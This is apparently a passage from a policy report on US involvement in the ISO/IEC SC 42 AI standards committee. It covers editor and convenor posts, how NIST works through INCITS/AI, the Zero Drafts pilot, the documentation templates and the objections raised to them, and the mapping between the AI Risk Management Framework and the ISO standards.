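The unanimous resolutions are weaker evidence, since a country may let a proposal pass that it cares little about. Still, they show that the United States did not oppose the work that followed ISO/IEC 42001. In Seoul, SC 42 registered preliminary work on how to audit an AI management system, with a Japanese editor, and approved a proposal for a handbook to help small and medium-sized businesses use the standard. In Versailles, it agreed to set up JWG 6, a joint group with ISO's conformity assessment committee. The group was to write a framework for schemes that assess AI systems themselves, going beyond the management systems that ISO/IEC 42001 covers.

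The performance standard is the clearest sign of active American involvement. In Seoul, SC 42 proposed Lingzhong Meng of China and Michael Thieme of the United States as joint editors. INCITS listed Thieme as secretary of INCITS/AI in November 2025. The project passed its ballot, since it appeared in the 2025 business plan as number 4213.

### Editors, convenors and the comparison with China

An editor has no extra vote but works through the comments on a draft, and so has some say over its wording. Counting editors is therefore one way to measure influence when ballots are closed. SC 42 periodically reappoints its editors, and the names for three of its October meetings are public:

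| Meeting | Editor posts renewed | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 13 | 2 | 1 |
| October 2020 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| October 2024 | 27 | 2 | 2 |

The United States was a middling contributor in 2024 by number of posts. It had two, both held by Stephen Kwan, for a document on visualising data quality and a technical report on beneficial AI systems. Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom each had four, and Korea had three.

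The count has weaknesses. An editor can leave the list after finishing the job, as may have happened with Orit Levin, the American editor of a 2020 report on trustworthiness. The lists also omit newly appointed editors, such as Fred Bane of the United States, whom SC 42 appointed at the same Versailles meeting to edit preliminary work on methods for processing human language. One editor of a widely used standard may also have more effect than several editors of technical reports that contain no requirements.

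The United States holds a larger share of the senior posts than of the editor posts. In September 2025, Americans were still SC 42's chair and committee manager, and Boyd still convened working group 2. Another American, Jim Northey, co-convened the joint group on AI in finance, but on behalf of ISO's financial services committee. Counting only convenors from SC 42's side, Ireland convened three of the 11 working groups and joint working groups, Japan two, and the United States and China one each. Ireland's three included working group 1, where Marta Janczarski had taken over from Cotton.

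China gives a much larger number for its own role, stating in November 2026 that it leads 29 foundational AI standards. SC 42 had 40 published documents and 61 active projects in September 2025, so 29 would be more than a quarter of the total if all of them were SC 42 standards. China's two posts at Versailles do not disprove the figure, because they were renewals at a single meeting. A country could claim to lead a standard because it proposed the project, supplied an editor or co-editor, or convened the working group, and it could keep counting the standard after publication. A fair comparison would need a US total counted the same way, which neither INCITS nor ANSI has published.

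## How NIST works through the committee

NIST, the federal government's standards laboratory, can't vote in SC 42 or propose a project there in its own name. To influence an SC 42 standard, it joins INCITS/AI, pays the committee's fee and tries to persuade the other members.

### Why the government uses a private committee

NIST's work through the committee follows from the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, which tells federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies, such as ISO or INCITS, instead of writing their own. An agency can decline to use such a standard if it would conflict with the law or be impractical, but the agency must explain why. The Act also tells agencies to take part in these bodies' work when doing so serves the public interest and fits the agency's mission and budget.

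The White House budget office gives more detailed instructions in OMB Circular A-119, which it last revised in 2016. Under the circular, officials should take part on an equal footing with other members and avoid dominating a committee or appearing to dominate it. Taking part does not mean that an agency endorses the resulting standard.

Federal agencies therefore vote separately in INCITS/AI. NIST and the Food and Drug Administration, for example, could take opposite sides. Even if all the federal members agreed, they would normally be too few to block a position.

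### NIST's plans and current federal policy

NIST has written two national plans for AI standards, both on presidential orders. The first, in August 2019, called for deeper and more consistent federal engagement in standards work, better coordination between agencies, and more research to support standards. It left the private sector in the lead.

The second, *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards*, came out in July 2024. It put more emphasis on other countries' participation and on whether the science on a subject was mature enough for a standard. Its priorities included terminology, measurement, and transparency between the companies that build AI and those that use it. President Trump revoked the order that called for the plan in January 2025, but NIST took up the same three subjects in a new project two months later.

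The Trump administration has kept standards work in its AI policy and tied that work more openly to competition with China. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, called on the government to use the US position in international standards bodies to promote innovation and counter authoritarian influence. It also assigned NIST to bring companies and researchers together on national AI standards for fields such as healthcare and energy. The administration still votes in INCITS/AI only through the agencies that are members.

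More recently, Executive Order 14434 directed agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", according to *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026) from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal medical research agency. NIH took its definition from the existing legal definition of AI, so the new name does not refer only to systems more capable than people. NIST's main AI web page now uses the new name too. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), last revised on 30 September 2026, still lists developing guidelines and standards among the agency's aims.

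### NIST staff in SC 42

The most senior SC 42 post known to have gone to a NIST employee is convenor of WG 2, the data working group. Wo Chang held it before David Boyd. SC 42 reconfirmed the convenor of WG 2 for another term in October 2021, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1, and thanked the group's "past and interim convenors" in April 2023, so Chang probably stepped down between those meetings.

No public list names a NIST employee as an SC 42 convenor in 2026, and the four INCITS/AI officers listed in November 2025 worked for companies. But NIST's planned purchases for 2027 include a seat on the INCITS Executive Board, which gives it a second place to vote.

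Jesse Dunietz leads NIST's AI Standards and Guidelines Group. He and a co-author wrote a draft that NIST intends to send to INCITS/AI. Whether he also represents NIST on the committee is not public.

### The Zero Drafts pilot

NIST launched its Zero Drafts pilot in March 2025. A zero draft is a preliminary standard that NIST writes with public input and then offers to a standards body. NIST wanted to address repeated complaints that AI standards take too long and that too few kinds of people help write them. The two problems are hard to fix together because consulting more people usually takes more time.

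NIST began by asking the public which of four topics mattered most. It chose documentation of AI datasets and models, and AI testing and evaluation. It set aside labelling of synthetic content and a common vocabulary for the parts of AI systems. For each chosen topic, NIST publishes an outline, takes comments, writes a full draft, and revises it after more comments. It then submits the result to a standards body.

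| Stage | Testing and evaluation | Documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Outline | July 2025 | September 2025 |
| Comments on the outline due | 12 September 2025 | 17 October 2025 |
| First full draft | Not out by 30 July 2026 | July 2026 |
| Comments on the draft due | No date set | 16 September 2026 |

Anyone can email comments without joining INCITS or paying a fee, and the comments become part of the public record. According to Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, NIST also gathers views through its AI consortium, listening sessions run by outside organisations, and a federal working group on AI standards. In its latest call for comments, NIST asked people to disclose any use of AI assistants because it wanted practical experience that an assistant could not easily supply.

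This is much more open than INCITS/AI. The US Chamber of Commerce and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, both commented on the documentation outline. Neither was on INCITS/AI's April 2024 membership list.

#### The testing outline

NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) proposes a general framework that would help organisations decide what they need to find out about a system and which methods could provide that information. It doesn't give detailed instructions on methods because NIST thought they were changing too quickly to standardise.

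NIST proposed distinguishing four terms that people often use loosely. Evaluation is the broad activity of judging whether something meets a set of criteria. Verification checks a system against its specification, while validation checks whether it meets the needs of a particular use. Testing is one method of evaluation that follows a fixed, repeatable procedure.

Suppose a bank orders a chatbot that must answer within two seconds. The developer can verify the response time, but the bank still has to validate that the chatbot helps its customers, because it could easily be fast enough and still not help them.

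The outline also describes limits. Formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) is generally not achievable for large models. Many results will be probabilities, which the people who receive them need to understand.

### What would have to happen next

NIST named INCITS/AI as the recipient of the testing draft and, in its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI Datasets* (2025), of the documentation draft. No submission of either appears to have been reported by early December 2026. Before submitting the documentation draft, NIST had to consider the comments due in September and publish a final version. INCITS/AI could have received a draft without a public announcement.

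Once INCITS/AI has a draft, it must decide whether to propose the draft as an American project, usually with the Executive Board's approval. The proposal must then pass a new project ballot in SC 42. If it passes, SC 42's experts can rewrite the text before the later ballots, and NIST does not expect to maintain its own version.

NIST wrote in 2025 that it would have no more influence over the result than a typical contributor. The July 2026 draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), says that the agency expected to "contribute heavily" but would be "just one voice among many".

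NIST has more influence than its votes suggest because it writes the first draft, choosing the topic, scope and initial wording. A member that dislikes a clause must persuade two-thirds of the committee to make a change the US position. Experts from other countries don't face this requirement, so NIST's advantage is greatest before the text leaves the United States.

It is too early to say whether the pilot saves time. NIST took about 16 months to get from the launch to its first full draft, and the formal process had not started by then. The work will be worthwhile if it lets SC 42 skip some of its early drafting. If other countries want a different scope, much of it may have to be repeated.

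### What the documentation draft asks for

The July 2026 draft covers public documentation of datasets and models. A dataset's documentation might explain where the data came from and whether it contains personal information. A model's documentation might cover its intended uses, training and test results. The draft applies even if the dataset or model itself is private.

Amironesei and Dunietz wrote it in the language of ISO and the IEC, in which "shall" marks what an organisation must do to claim that its documentation conforms to the standard, and "should" marks a recommendation. They stress that neither word creates a legal duty.

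The draft has a basic template for datasets and another for models. Each comes with a more detailed version, or default profile, that organisations can use instead. The dataset version works like this:

| Subject | Basic template | Default profile |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the dataset | Required | Required |
| Intended use | Optional | Recommended in some cases |
| Usage rights | Optional | Required if outsiders can access the data under specific terms |
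| Contents and origin | Recommended | Required |
| Evaluation | Optional | Required if the data has a defined use, or if public evidence links it or similar data to harm |
| Maintenance | Optional | Recommended in some cases |
| Governance | Recommended | Recommended |

The requirements for models are lighter. The basic template requires only enough information to identify the model. The default profile recommends, but does not require, information on design, training and evaluation. A developer could therefore conform without publishing any test results.

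Amironesei and Dunietz note that certification schemes can turn recommendations into requirements. Any interested party can also write a profile for a particular field. A profile for medical data, for example, might require a privacy policy, while one for astronomical images might leave it optional. Profiles can add to the basic template's requirements but can't remove them.

### Objections from business and civil society

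The Chamber of Commerce supported the project but wanted less prescriptive language. In comments on the 2025 outline, Richards (2025), who directs technology policy there, asked NIST to leave out a model's algorithm types, number of parameters and training settings (hyperparameters). He also warned that disclosing training data in detail could breach licences and contracts and expose companies to lawsuits.

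NIST kept all three items in the July 2026 draft, but a developer may omit all of them. The default profile recommends a description of each training dataset. If a developer can't disclose a dataset, it should still describe what readers are likely to need to know, as far as its own objectives allow. This largely addresses the Chamber's concerns about confidentiality, but it also lets developers decide how much to reveal about some of the subjects outsiders would most like to check.

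CDT objected that NIST had limited the outline to datasets and models. CDT argued that many serious risks come from the way the parts of an AI system interact, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, a summary by a civil society project. NIST had left out whole systems on the grounds that researchers had studied their documentation less thoroughly. CDT replied that several research frameworks for documenting whole systems already existed, and asked NIST to at least name such documentation as future work.

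NIST kept the narrower scope in July 2026 and left whole systems to future work. Its definition of a model covers only the architecture and parameters. A chatbot's developer could therefore document the language model without describing the separate filter that blocks harmful answers. Amironesei and Dunietz defended the limit, saying they had found no principled way to include some components outside the model without covering the whole system. That is a reasonable explanation, but CDT's point still matters to a buyer, who gets the model and the filter together. INCITS/AI or SC 42 could widen the scope later.

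### The AI Risk Management Framework and the ISO standards

NIST itself published the first full version of its best-known AI document, the AI Risk Management Framework, in January 2023 as voluntary guidance. Neither INCITS/AI nor SC 42 voted on it. The framework has four functions: Govern (an organisation's policies and responsibilities), Map (the setting in which it uses AI), Measure (the size of the risks) and Manage (the response to them).

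The SC 42 documents closest to NIST's framework are ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risk, without requirements for certification, and builds on ISO 31000, a general risk management standard. NIST has published mappings, called crosswalks, between its framework and both standards. These help a company reuse work it has already done, but following the framework does not by itself earn a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001.

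ITI had pressed for this kind of link in April 2022, when the framework was still an early draft. ITI (2022) asked NIST to align it with the ISO/IEC drafts then in progress, especially ISO/IEC 23894, or at least to map the terms. It offered its own comparison:

| NIST's draft framework | ISO/IEC 23894 draft |
|---|---|
| Map | Communication and consultation; scope, context and criteria |
| Measure | Risk assessment: identifying, analysing and evaluating risks |
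| Manage | Risk treatment |

In a hypothetical example of the Measure row, a hospital is considering software that looks for fractures in X-rays. Its staff identify a risk that the software misses small fractures in older patients. They analyse the risk by finding out how often this happens and how much harm it does, then evaluate it against the error rate the hospital has decided to accept. These steps are Measure in NIST's terms and risk assessment in ISO/IEC terms. If the error rate is too high, having a radiologist check every scan would fall under NIST's Manage and ISO/IEC's risk treatment.

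The match was incomplete. ITI thought NIST's draft gave too little weight to two ISO/IEC steps: monitoring and review, and recording and reporting. ITI also asked for a separate "Respond" function for incidents. NIST kept its four functions in the final framework and published the mappings alongside it, which was closer to ITI's second choice than to the full alignment ITI preferred.

ITI runs INCITS, but it wrote this letter as a trade association on behalf of its member companies. It was not speaking for INCITS/AI, and its comments were not a US position on any SC 42 draft.
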